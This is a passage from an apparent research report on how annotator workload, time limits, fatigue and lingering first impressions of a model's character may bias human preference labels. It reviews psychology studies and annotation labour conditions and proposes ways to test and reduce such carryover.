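The two experiments by Gilbert and colleagues were small, and their results are so imprecise that the true effects could be large or too small to matter. In the first, the extra task shrank the gap between topics by 2.12 points, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 4.2. In the second, preparing for a speech widened the gap between speakers by 3.1 points, with an interval from about 0.3 to 5.9. The effect of being busy on the use of circumstances explained about 9% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the first experiment and 10% in the second (partial eta squared).

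Each analysis divided 47 people among four groups, and the second left out 16 others who had seen through the deception. Gilbert and colleagues also found that students corrected less for the topics the better they had memorised them, which fits their account. But the two correlations, 0.56 and −0.61, came from 11 and 13 people, and the first is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

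Kruglanski's summary of the experiments on closure gives the direction of the effects but not their size. Several experiments found effects of time pressure in the same direction, though they come from overlapping teams and date from the 1980s and 1990s.

FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists a successful replication of the tendency to infer attitudes from behaviour in its entry on *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*. In that study, part of the large Many Labs 2 project, people inferred an essay writer's attitude partly from what the writer had done, despite the constraints on the writer. This supports the initial inference in Gilbert's account, but not the claim that busy people correct it less.

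The evidence for primacy effects is less consistent. Solomon Asch's classic demonstrations in 1946 used lists of traits. For example, Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, says people typically rate someone described as "fun, witty, and vicious" more favourably than someone described with the same words in reverse. According to FORRT's record for Asch's study, Sullivan found a small primacy effect. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reports a much larger preregistered project in which 1,395 people judged videos of 200 others in ten situations. The researchers expected a primacy effect, but judgements from later situations were more closely related to overall impressions.

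Reading many answers from one model is more like watching someone in ten situations than like reading a list of three adjectives. The result makes it unsafe to assume that an annotator's first impression of a model will normally dominate. It doesn't refute Kruglanski, who expects early information to dominate mainly when people are under pressure, because the project didn't test pressure.

An annotator who is short of time may rely on a model's apparent competence as readily as on its apparent warmth. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Nauts and colleagues (2014) repeated Asch's work and found no evidence that warmth influences impressions more than competence does.

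Many psychologists once explained fatigue by ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited store that runs down with use. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested this on 2,141 people with a single preregistered procedure. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, according to a summary by the company Risely. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, acknowledge that findings in their field have done badly in such projects, but consider explanations other than the original research being wrong. Baumeister helped propose ego depletion. Kruglanski's account assumes only that tired people find thinking unpleasant, not that they have used up a limited store, so the 2016 result doesn't count directly against it.

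Evidence from real workplaces is also disputed. A study of Israeli parole judges found that they granted fewer requests as a session went on and more again after a break, which many people attributed to tiredness. Critics replied that the order of the cases wasn't random and could have produced the pattern. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar decline among nurses who assess patients by telephone and reported the result in their title, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. Risely puts the sample at 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

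These workplace studies measured whether tired people make easier or safer decisions, not whether they rely more on someone's character. Records of annotation work are more relevant to fatigue in labelling. The psychology alone gives more reason to expect time pressure to make impressions count for more than to expect fatigue to do so, because several experiments support the effect of time pressure, while the evidence for fatigue comes largely from one group of students after an exam.

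### A model with two weights

A small extension of the Bradley-Terry model makes the possible effect on labels easier to see. Suppose an annotator compares responses A and B, which differ in quality (Q) and in how appealing the model's character seems (C). The log-odds of choosing A, meaning the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B, are:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = a\,(Q_A-Q_B) + b\,(C_A-C_B)$$

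The weight the annotator gives to quality is a, and the weight they give to character, whether deliberately or through a halo effect, is b. Suppose A is worse than B by one unit and warmer by one unit. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the log-odds of choosing A are −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, so the annotator chooses A 35.4% of the time. If a falls to 0.5 and b rises to 0.6 under load, the log-odds become −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, and the annotator chooses A, the worse answer, 52.5% of the time. These weights are invented, and nobody has estimated them experimentally for annotators.

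Both psychological accounts fit into this equation. An annotator who stops taking in evidence after an early impression gives less weight to quality, so a falls. An annotator who doesn't allow for a prompt that called for a curt reply reads too much into the curtness, which has much the same effect as a larger b.

The ratio b/a is the amount of quality the annotator will give up for one unit of warmth. It rises from 0.4 to 1.2 in the example. The table shows that most of the change in A's share comes from the lower weight on quality, so impressions can count for relatively more even if annotators respond to them no more strongly than before.

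| Annotator | a | b | Chooses the warmer, worse answer | Chooses the warmer of two equally good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 1 | 0.4 | 35.4% | 59.9% |
| Gives less weight to quality | 0.5 | 0.4 | 47.5% | 59.9% |
| Also gives more weight to character | 0.5 | 0.6 | 52.5% | 64.6% |
| Is only more erratic | 0.5 | 0.2 | 42.6% | 55.0% |

The last row describes an annotator whose choices have become more random. Both weights halve, so the ratio between them stays at 0.4. The warmer, worse answer's win rate still rises from 35.4% to 42.6%, because random choices pull every percentage towards 50%. A higher win rate for warm but inferior answers under heavy workload therefore doesn't alone show that annotators rely more on character. Pairs of equally good answers help to distinguish the two explanations, because the warmer answer wins less often if annotators are only more random and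 more often if they give character more weight.

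## Setting the pace and length of annotation work

Whoever runs an annotation project largely sets the workload by deciding how long annotators have for each item, how many hours they work and whether they earn less if they read slowly. Workers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe short time limits and close monitoring, and two studies of other annotation work found that labels changed as people kept working. Neither study measured impressions of character, so the idea that tired annotators are influenced more by a model's manner still rests on psychology research.

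### Working conditions

The most detailed recent account is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy organisation TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those workers said the time was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for this reason.

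One worker who checked facts all day had five minutes per task, and the employer monitored the time closely. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, anyone who exceeded the maximum time lost all pay for the task. A worker at Telus, another contractor, said that reviewing a video for ten minutes earned only five minutes' pay.

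Respondents earned a median wage of $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for time without tasks. More than half had another job.

Journalists have described similar conditions. Fraizer reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025) that the contractor GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 people to work on Google's AI products, some of whom graded and rewrote model responses. Pay started at $16 an hour, and one team heard that its workload would rise after layoffs. Google replied that GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, was responsible for the workers' conditions. *Humans in the machine*, published by bianet, describes a contractor on a project for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for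 each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

These accounts are good evidence that some people who train and check AI models work against short time limits, but weaker evidence of how common this is. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, and the respondents included content moderators and people who rated search results. Few accounts clearly concern preference labelling. In one, from AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an Outlier worker in India compared pairs of answers for about five hours a day over three days.

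Nobody in these accounts compared the same workers' labels with and without a time limit. The workers believed that hurrying made them less accurate, which is plausible, but any effect on preference labels is an inference. If annotators skip long tasks, the long responses may go mainly to people who read fast or are willing to rush, even when the software assigned the tasks at random, but this is also an inference.

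### How many comparisons fit into an hour

A five-minute limit on each comparison can leave little time for judging the responses. An annotator who reads 250 words a minute needs three minutes to read a 50-word prompt and two 350-word responses, which leaves two minutes to compare the responses, check a claim and fill in the form. If breaks take ten minutes of each hour, the annotator can complete ten comparisons in that hour.

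More generally, the number of comparisons per hour is:

$$N = \frac{60-B}{W/v + J}$$

B is the minutes of break per hour, W the words to read per comparison, v the reading speed in words per minute, and J the minutes needed to judge. The table uses the same prompt, reading speed and breaks, and its last column allows two minutes for judging.

| Length of each response | Words to read | Reading time | Time left from five minutes | Full comparisons per hour without the limit |
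|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 150 | 36 s | 4 min 24 s | 19 |
| 350 words | 750 | 3 min | 2 min | 10 |
| 500 words | 1,050 | 4 min 12 s | 48 s | 8 |
| 800 words | 1,650 | 6 min 36 s | None | 5 |

These inputs are all assumptions. A collector should replace them with the actual length of the responses and times from a pilot in which annotators have no time limit. Two minutes is probably too little time to judge a response with several claims to check.

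The same time limit can put much more pressure on slow readers, who may be reading in a second language, than on fast ones. With 750 words and a five-minute limit, someone who reads 300 words a minute has two and a half minutes left to judge, while someone who reads 200 has only 75 seconds.

An annotator can notice a confident tone in the first few sentences, but finding a false claim may require reading to the end and looking something up. In the two-weight model, running out of time should therefore lower the weight on quality before it lowers the weight on character.

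### How labels change as people keep working

In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed labels collected for Bing, in which judges scored how good a web page was for a particular search. After conversion to a 100-point scale, average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it depending on the judge's local time, and were lowest late at night. They varied less by day of the week, from 1.02 points below the mean to 1.22 above it.

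Scores also rose by 1.09 points for each hour of a session, and consecutive scores became more alike. Judges spent 0.16 seconds less on each successive label. The researchers suspected that tired judges found it easier to assume a page was adequate than to check it thoroughly.

These shifts are small compared with the differences between judges. The middle half of judges spanned 13 points even after the researchers adjusted for session length. But versions of the search engine usually differed by only a few points, so the time of day could hide or reverse a real difference between them.

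This kind of drift is a bigger problem for ratings than for comparisons, where equal rises cancel out. The narrowing of scores could affect both, because an annotator who finds every response adequate has less reason to prefer one and may choose on a minor cue.

The first label of a session seems to have acted as an anchor for later ones. When it was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". When it was "bad", they were 9% more likely to be "bad". Generous judges would account for some of this pattern because they score everything highly, but they wouldn't explain why the chance of matching the first label was highest for the second label and then fell until some time after the tenth.

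Judges also scored a page half a point higher for each previous time they had seen a page from the same website. An annotator might similarly warm to a model whose style they recognise, but the comparison is limited because the judges weren't conversing with the websites, and the researchers didn't ask them what they thought of the sites.

Microsoft had trained the judges in this study, audited them continually and paid them by the hour. Thomas and colleagues expected larger effects among workers with less training and more incentive to hurry.

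In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, although one student's trend was weaker and less consistent. Agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

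Longer runs of the same label can mean that an annotator has stopped paying attention, but they also depend on how common each label is. Given the proportions of positive, negative and neutral tweets in the final dataset, a careful annotator labelling tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 tweets on average. The early runs were a little shorter than that and the late ones a little longer, so a change in the mix of tweets could explain some of the increase.

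The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they took more than a day. But these gaps grew during the project, from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last, so their effect is hard to separate from that of fatigue or the university deadlines that the researchers think caused the delays. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels, because three annotators who are tired in the same way, or charmed by the same response, may agree more.

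### Time limits and pay

A time limit makes costs predictable and closes abandoned tasks, but it does harm when the same limit applies to short and long items. A safer limit would increase with the word count and assume a slow reader. For example, 750 words take five minutes to read at 150 words a minute, so allowing another five minutes for judging would give a limit of ten minutes. Annotators should also be able to ask for more time without losing pay.

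Generous time limits cost money, and they fail if managers still compare annotators by speed. One contractor interviewed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity described the stress of not knowing whether they were ahead of their colleagues or about average. Annotators in that position may treat the average time as the limit, even if the form allows more.

Payment per comparison creates similar pressure even without a time limit. At $1.50 per comparison, an annotator who reads everything and finishes ten in an hour would earn $15, the median wage in the survey. Another who reads half the text, decides in 30 seconds and finishes 25 in 50 minutes would earn $37.50.

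Hourly pay removes the reward for skimming, but the collector then pays for slow work, some of which will be idling. At $15 an hour, each label costs $1.50 if the annotator completes ten comparisons an hour and 60 cents if they complete 25. The faster pace buys more labels for the same money, but a larger dataset would still contain any preference annotators share for whichever response sounds better at a glance.

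The drift among Bing's judges suggests that hourly pay doesn't prevent fatigue. Hourly pay also doesn't remove the incentive to rush when the employer pays only for the estimated time, as the Telus worker described, because slow readers then lose money as they would if paid per item. Paying annotators for the time they spend waiting for tasks would remove another reason to rush once tasks arrive.

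### Breaks, order and mixed tasks

Thomas and colleagues suggest capping the number of items a person labels in one session or day. They did not test a cap, and the right number for preference labels is unknown. A cap makes sense if label quality drops late in a session or day, but it reduces annotators' income and slows collection. Many annotators have other jobs, so a cap may also lead them to work on another platform, and they may arrive tired for the next session. Short paid breaks avoid the loss of income, though annotators may not take them if someone is counting how many items they label.

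*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a Kenyan worker for the outsourcing firm Sama whose shift ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. while a tracking system recorded her bathroom breaks and productivity. She was training Meta's AI systems, though not necessarily by comparing responses. Her shift covered the hours when Bing's judges gave their lowest scores. The judges' scores rose as they worked longer during the day but fell as they worked longer overnight, so a collector can't correct every shift by subtracting the same number of points per hour.

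Random order keeps the same prompts from always reaching tired annotators. Mixing topics within a session also makes consecutive items more clearly different, which Thomas and colleagues think may weaken anchoring. But annotators then have to keep switching subjects. Someone checking medical answers may work faster and more accurately if they can look up a condition once and judge several responses about it. Shuffling also can't change the order of turns within a conversation.

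Collectors should swap which side each response appears on, which takes little effort. In a test with 1,000 untrained judges, 32% preferred a page of search results with a glaring green background when it was on the left, and 21% did when it was on the right. When experienced judges compared ordinary pages, the left-hand page had an advantage of about 2%. Swapping sides balances this bias across the dataset but doesn't remove it from any single label.

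If annotators rate each response separately, responses from all models should be sent out at the same time, so that one model's ratings don't all come from the morning and another's from midnight. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all annotators finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. That was realistic for tweets, which took seconds to label. But at ten comparisons an hour, a batch of 500 would take 50 hours, so the window would create the time pressure that a collector wants to avoid. An annotator working four hours a day could finish about 80 comparisons in two days. Repeating some items in a later batch would show whether annotators' standards had changed.

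Variety may relieve boredom, but switching between different jobs may slightly reduce accuracy. Among more than 100,000 workers on Microsoft's platform, accuracy on items with known answers was about 0.3% lower for each additional application a person used in a day. The researchers didn't claim that switching caused this, since people may switch because they are doing badly. The effect is small enough that a collector needn't forbid switching. In preference labelling, the greater risk is probably that someone carries over the wrong instructions, for instance by continuing to reward tact after moving to a task where only accuracy matters. A short reminder and a practice item would help, and would take a minute or two.

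### Review and completion times

In laboratory studies, people who expected to have to justify their impressions relied less on early information. That is a reason to review annotators' labels. A reviewer could check the facts in a random sample of pairs and discuss disagreements with the annotator. This takes skilled reviewers' time, and it does little good if the model's confident tone sways the reviewer too. For pairs that differ mainly in tact, a reviewer can ask for a reason but usually can't call the choice wrong.

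Review can also teach annotators to guess what the reviewer wants. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% of respondents found the standards for keeping their job somewhat or very unclear. Of the 31% who had been suspended, 88% were not paid during the suspension. A former Outlier worker said that when people disputed reviews, managers told them to produce more good work and raise their average. According to Fraizer, content moderators at GlobalLogic had to maintain 97% accuracy, while managers forbade them from asking one another too many questions. Annotators in such jobs have good reason to choose whatever seems safest. The laboratory studies of accountability did not put anyone's income at risk, so the benefits they found may not carry over to these jobs.

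Test items take less work than full review. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend giving annotators a small fixed set from training at the start of each batch, to reveal changes in their standards. However, annotators may remember the items, or recognise them as tests and take more care. The researchers also suggest an alert when mean run length passes a threshold such as 1.8. That threshold would be too low for comparisons. If the better response is equally likely to be on the left or the right, runs of the same side average 2 by chance, so the alert would go off regularly.

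Completion time is easy to record, but it can be misleading. An annotator who takes eight minutes may have been checking a citation or may have been interrupted. On Microsoft's platform, more than half of the judges used more than one application within any twelve-minute window, so a long gap could also mean that someone was doing another job. A fast label isn't necessarily careless either. The median time between the students' labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to less than 9 by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped, and they spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on those they didn't.

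Completion times too short for reading are more useful. Someone who labels a 750-word comparison in 20 seconds can't have read it all, though they may have found a disqualifying error in the first line. A collector could review those labels and ask the annotator about them before withholding pay.

### Checking the design before collection

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts twelve questions from business psychology for people who design labelling tasks. One is whether workers could be swayed by how much they like the items, which in preference labelling would include liking the model. Others are whether an earlier item could become an anchor, whether workers know at the start how long the task will take, and whether they have reason to doubt they will be paid fairly. The question about halo effects covers any irrelevant information,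 not only an impression that spreads from one quality to another.

Draws and colleagues recommend using the checklist before collection, when the design can still change. A collector who finds a likely bias can measure it, redesign the task to reduce it, or record it as a limitation for later users of the data. Going through the twelve questions takes little time, but a "yes" means only that a bias is possible. When Draws and colleagues applied the list to crowdsourcing studies from 2018 to 2020, they found that such biases could have affected most of the studies and that researchers had rarely checked for them.

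A preference dataset should include the response lengths, time limit and pay rule alongside the labels. Without them, someone who later finds that annotators favoured confident responses can't tell whether the annotators had time to read the alternatives.

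## Keeping early impressions from carrying over into later labels

Carryover is the influence of an earlier response, or of the impression it left, on an annotator's label for a later one. Among Bing's judges, the first label of a session seemed to bias later labels towards it. An annotator's first impression of a model could have a similar effect, so that a charming opening answer still helps the model twenty labels later. The amount of carryover in a dataset depends largely on the kind of label the collector asks for.

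### When a liking for the model cancels out

Suppose the annotator in the two-weight model also has an opinion of the model that wrote each response. Call this opinion I and its weight c. The log-odds of choosing response A become:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = a\,(Q_A-Q_B) + b\,(C_A-C_B) + c\,(I_A-I_B)$$

The last term is zero when one model wrote both responses, as in PRISM's later turns, because I_A equals I_B. It can still affect the label when two models wrote them and the annotator can tell which is which. Suppose c is 0.5, the responses are equally good and equally appealing, and the annotator's opinion of A's model is one unit higher than their opinion of B's. A then wins 62% of the time.

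A general liking for a model can raise its ratings, and near the top of the scale it can even change the gap between two responses. If the liking adds ten points on a 100-point scale, responses that would have scored 98 and 90 both score 100, and converting the ratings into a comparison gives a tie. A thumbs up concerns a single response, so the effect of the liking can't be removed by subtracting one response's score from another's. If the liking added one unit to the log-odds of a thumbs up, a user who would otherwise click it half the time would click it 73% of the time.

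An impression can still indirectly affect a comparison between two responses from the same model. An annotator who trusts the model may stop reading closely, which lowers the weight on quality. They may also interpret ambiguity kindly. Suppose a user asks when to leave home for a 3 p.m. flight, and one response names a time while the other suggests leaving "in good time". An annotator who likes the model may find the vague answer tactful, while one who is irritated by the model may find it lazy. If the clear answer is better by one unit and a is 1, an annotator with no opinion of the model picks it 73% of the time. This falls to 62% if a kind reading adds half a unit to the vague answer, and rises to 82% if a hostile reading subtracts half a unit.

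When annotators chat with a model, their impressions of it can also affect its later replies through the messages they write. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had a language model score each message for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and found that each side's score predicted the other's next score. An extra point in the user's message was associated with 0.15 extra points in the model's next reply, and an extra point in the model's reply with 0.06 extra points in the user's next message. These are only associations, but they suggest that a friendly start can produce friendlier replies later. The later labels would then differ partly because the responses differ.

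### How quickly an impression might fade

A simple rule for how impressions change is that each new response moves the impression a fixed fraction of the way towards itself:

$$I_{\text{new}} = I_{\text{old}} + f\,(R - I_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose each new response moves an annotator's impression of the model a fraction f of the way toward R, the character that response shows. After n more responses, (1 − f)ⁿ of the first impression remains.

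| Further responses | Remaining if f = 0.3 | Remaining if f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% |
| 20 | Less than 0.1% | 12% |

An annotator who simply averaged six responses would give the first one a weight of one-sixth, which is also 17%. The first response therefore has no special advantage by that point if the fraction is 0.3, but it has three and a half times that weight if the fraction is 0.1. Each later turn in PRISM showed two responses, so an annotator would see five more in only two or three turns.

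Both fractions are illustrative, and the rule is a simplification. One insulting reply would probably shift an impression further than several bland ones. The rule also assumes that annotators see each new response accurately. If they see it as halfway between what it is and what they expected, a fraction of 0.3 has the effect of 0.15, and 44% of the first impression remains after five responses.

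### What later thought can correct

Some experimental evidence suggests that people interpret new information through an old impression. *Thinking Backward* (Gilbert and Osborne, 1989) reused the silent videos of an anxious-looking woman to test whether people who had misjudged her while busy could correct the mistake later.

In the first experiment, half of 40 students kept an eight-digit number in mind while watching a subtitled video of a woman. These busy students rated her as equally anxious by nature whether the subtitles gave her embarrassing or harmless topics, although they all remembered the topics. They then stopped rehearsing the number and spent five minutes writing about what kind of person she was. Their new ratings matched those of students who had never been busy.

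Free time alone didn't produce this recovery. In another experiment, students who had been busy earlier spent six minutes imagining either the woman or themselves in situations such as arriving at a party full of strangers. Those who imagined the woman corrected their view of her, while those who imagined themselves did so only after they too had thought about her.

Gilbert and Osborne then tested what happens when new information arrives before the correction. Thirty students watched the woman apparently discussing embarrassing topics while they rehearsed the number. Afterwards they heard a dull 20-second interview in which she mentioned details such as her degree subject and how long she had lived in Texas. Students who wrote about her before the interview rated her anxiety 6.8 on a 13-point scale, close to the midpoint of 7. Those who wrote after it rated her 9.3, and those who never wrote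 rated her 11.3.

A final experiment helps to explain the middle figure. Students who had no chance to reconsider heard anxiety in the dull interview, even in the woman's tone of voice. Students who reconsidered before hearing the interview heard no more anxiety in it than people who had never seen the video. Reconsidering late could therefore correct the original impression, but not the interpretations people had already drawn from it.

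Preference labels are interpretations of this kind. Suppose an annotator realises at the twelfth item that the model's first reply was curt because the user had asked for one word. They may change their mind about the model, but any harsh labels on items two to eleven stay in the dataset. It would be better to ask annotators about the circumstances straight after the first reply. Five minutes of writing would cost $1.25 per annotator at $15 an hour, so a collector might instead ask one question, such as whether the prompt called for a short answer. This suggestion extrapolates from psychology experiments in which students judged a person, and each group in the last two experiments had only ten people.

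### What a night's delay changes

Delay sometimes weakens first impressions too. In *First impressions or good endings?*, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024) ran nine studies with 569 people who opened boxes at an imaginary garage sale. Every box had the same total value, but the valuable objects came at the start, in the middle or at the end, or were spread evenly. Each box held 20 objects, most of them nearly worthless, and participants earned real money based on the boxes they chose (Duke Today, *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it*, 2024).

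People who judged the boxes soon after opening them strongly preferred those with early treasures and overestimated their value by about 10%. Sinclair and colleagues found significantly higher estimates for these boxes than for boxes with late treasures in five of the six same-day versions of the task. People were also worse at remembering which objects in the early-treasure boxes had been valuable. The researchers suggested that people had attached the value to the box instead of the objects, although those who overvalued the boxes most did not have noticeably worse memories. An annotator might similarly remember that a model was good but not which answer gave that impression.

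People who waited until the next day to judge the boxes liked all the clustered ones equally, no matter when the treasures came. But people who had already judged the boxes soon after opening them still preferred the ones with early treasures. The second result matters more for labelling, because annotators normally judge each response as soon as they have read it. A night's delay probably won't remove an impression they have already expressed in a rating. A data collector could have annotators read responses one day and label them the next, but they would forget details or have to read everything twice.

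Early preferences can also limit what people go on to see. *How first impressions can trap us into making suboptimal decisions* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which people stuck with an option they had liked early on, even when better ones were available. PRISM's design imposed this limit, because annotators never saw whether a model they had rejected in the first turn would have improved. PRISM-X kept all four models available. Behavioural signals, such as which model participants wrote to first, matched their stated favourite only 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance, so an early lean towards one model evidently didn't determine which one they ended up preferring.

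### Order and trust in annotation work

Studies of other annotation work have found that order affects labels, though not always because of an impression. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers scored five items, using all 120 possible orders. Scores for different items were closer together at the start, perhaps because workers saved the ends of the scale for more extreme items. The two weakest items scored lower the later they appeared, while the best item scored somewhat higher. A weak model whose responses came first would benefit from this effect even if no annotator had formed an impression of its character.

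Earlier items can also push labels in the opposite direction. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they scored the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have. By the same logic, a very warm answer could make an ordinary one seem cold. This is one person's report, but it means a test for carryover has to allow for this contrast effect as well as a lingering good impression.

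Even the order of questions about a single item can change how annotators label it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech before offensive language, and 39.3% when the order was reversed. Asking about warmth before accuracy may therefore produce different accuracy scores than asking about accuracy first.

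Trust in an AI system could build up in a similar way. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students labelled posts with the help of a model's suggestions. The researchers worried that a run of good suggestions would lead students to trust the model and accept its errors, but the students corrected many suggested labels, and the researchers concluded that they seemed fairly resistant to such errors. The students were checking labels and not conversing with the model, so the result is weak evidence about whether an early blunder makes annotators judge its later answers more harshly.

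### Persistent impressions and stable tastes

Annotators can give similar labels over time without remembering anything about a model. Someone who always likes long answers will keep rewarding a wordy model, even if the model's name is hidden. Chen and colleagues found such stable differences among PRISM participants, especially in how much weight they gave to length. But participants had a median of six conversations each, so the researchers could estimate any one person's weights only poorly. Information about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

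People's stated preferences about how an AI should behave appear to last for years. Kirk and colleagues contacted PRISM participants again in September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, and 530 took part. The share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When shown their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. Slightly under half edited the text, usually only a little. People may readily endorse something they know they wrote, so the 92% figure could overstate the stability. It also doesn't measure whether an impression of a particular model lasted, because participants were now judging different models under temporary names.

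The same ambiguity arises within a single session. After reading one response from each model, PRISM-X participants had 1.46 times higher odds of choosing the model with personalised fine-tuning than the untuned one. After several turns, they had about 1.7 times higher odds of ranking the fine-tuned model first than the untuned one. Participants may have stuck to their early impressions, or the fine-tuned model may have kept writing answers they liked.

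A taste applies to every model with a certain style, whereas an impression is tied to one model. To distinguish them, a researcher could secretly replace the model behind the name "Model A". If annotators still favoured Model A, that would suggest an impression. If they instead favoured whichever model had the original style, that would suggest a taste. This deceives annotators, so the researcher would need to explain it to them afterwards.

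### A randomised test for carryover

A cleaner test varies only the first response. The researcher writes one prompt and two answers that make the same factual claims, one warmly and the other curtly. A coin toss decides which answer each annotator sees from "Model A". Everyone then labels the same later responses, also attributed to "Model A". The two groups will have roughly equal numbers of people who like warmth, so stable tastes can't explain a consistent difference between the groups' later labels.

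The later responses have to be prepared in advance, because annotators who saw the warm answer might otherwise write warmer follow-up messages and get different replies. The later responses should also appear in a new conversation. Within the same conversation, an earlier reply can properly affect what counts as a good next reply, and a reward model's input usually includes that earlier reply. The input doesn't include the annotator's previous conversations, so if those affected the labels, identical text would get different labels with nothing in the input to explain the difference.

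Several kinds of later item would help show how the impression affects labels. The table gives the expected results for annotators who saw the warm answer, relative to those who saw the curt one.

| If the warm answer causes | Ratings of Model A | Clear against vague response, both from Model A | Model A against Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a general liking | Rise | No change | A wins more often |
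| Kinder readings of ambiguity | Rise, mainly for vague responses | The vague one wins more often | A wins more often when it is vague |
| Less careful reading | No clear direction | Choices move towards 50% | Choices move towards 50% |
| Contrast | Fall | No change if both fall equally | A wins less often |

The results could also be used to estimate the fraction in the updating rule. Suppose the groups differ by ten points on the first later item and by four points five items after that. The difference has shrunk to 0.4 of its original size over five steps, so about 0.4^(1/5) ≈ 0.83 of it remains after each step, and the fraction is about 0.17. Each annotator should see the later items in a random order, so that differences between the items don't explain the shrinking.

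Each annotator has only one first response, so precision depends mainly on the number of annotators, not the number of labels. If ratings of an item vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, 200 annotators in each group would be enough to estimate the difference between groups to within about five points either way. A smaller carryover effect could easily go unnoticed, although averaging over several items would help a little.

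A second version could vary quality by making the first answer right or wrong. The results would be harder to interpret, because an annotator who has caught a model in an error has good reason to check its next claim more carefully, and earlier errors are relevant evidence when the annotator can't check. A collector who wants labels to depend only on the response being judged would still want to know how large this effect is.

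### Hidden names, shuffled order, fresh conversations and split sessions

Hiding the models' names and reassigning them for each topic, as in PRISM-X, is easy and blocks the most direct form of carryover. Annotators may still recognise a model's style. In PRISM-X, first responses averaged 262 characters from the models with personalised prompts and 355 from the fine-tuned ones, a difference annotators could learn to notice. This method also prevents annotators from reporting that one model keeps repeating a mistake, and researchers from studying how trust in a model develops.

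Shuffling has to cover both the sequence of items and the positions within each comparison. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that people were more likely to choose the first of two consumer goods shown in quick succession. But in the four-panel window of PRISM-X, the last position had a small advantage, with 28.6% of top rankings against 23–24% for each of the others. A collector therefore can't assume which position will benefit. Shuffling the sequence, like swapping sides, balances carryover without removing it. It also gives every annotator a different run of preceding texts, which *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* suggests may explain some of the disagreement between annotators.

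Starting a fresh conversation for every label stops friendliness from building up over several turns, although annotators will still remember a model they can recognise. It also prevents annotators from seeing whether the model forgets what the user told it earlier or gives way when the user pushes back, which is a serious loss for anyone training a chat assistant.

Splitting the work over several days is the hardest of these measures to justify for carryover alone, because judging immediately seems to make a first impression last. It can also introduce shifts between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked whether uses of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. One marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day, with no trend within either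 batch. Because the items were in random order, the shift affected all groups of papers alike and distorted the overall rate more than comparisons between groups. Splitting the work also loses any annotators who don't come back.

The strictest option is to let each annotator judge each model only once. This removes nearly all carryover from a particular model, but it requires training many more people and makes individual tastes even harder to estimate than they were in PRISM. For ordinary pairwise labels, temporary names and shuffled positions are a sensible minimum. A collector who relies on ratings or thumbs-up/thumbs-down labels has more reason to use the stricter design, at least on a sample, because those labels don't cancel out a general liking for the model.

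## Testing whether workload changes the labels

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied annotators' workload and measured how strongly a model's character then influenced their preference labels. Psychologists have varied workload, but their participants judged people. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of model responses but not the workload. Bing's judges drifted in their judgments as they worked, but nobody randomly assigned how long each judge worked. Finding out whether workload matters for preference labels would require running the experiment or looking for traces of the effect in old records.

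### The closest randomised studies

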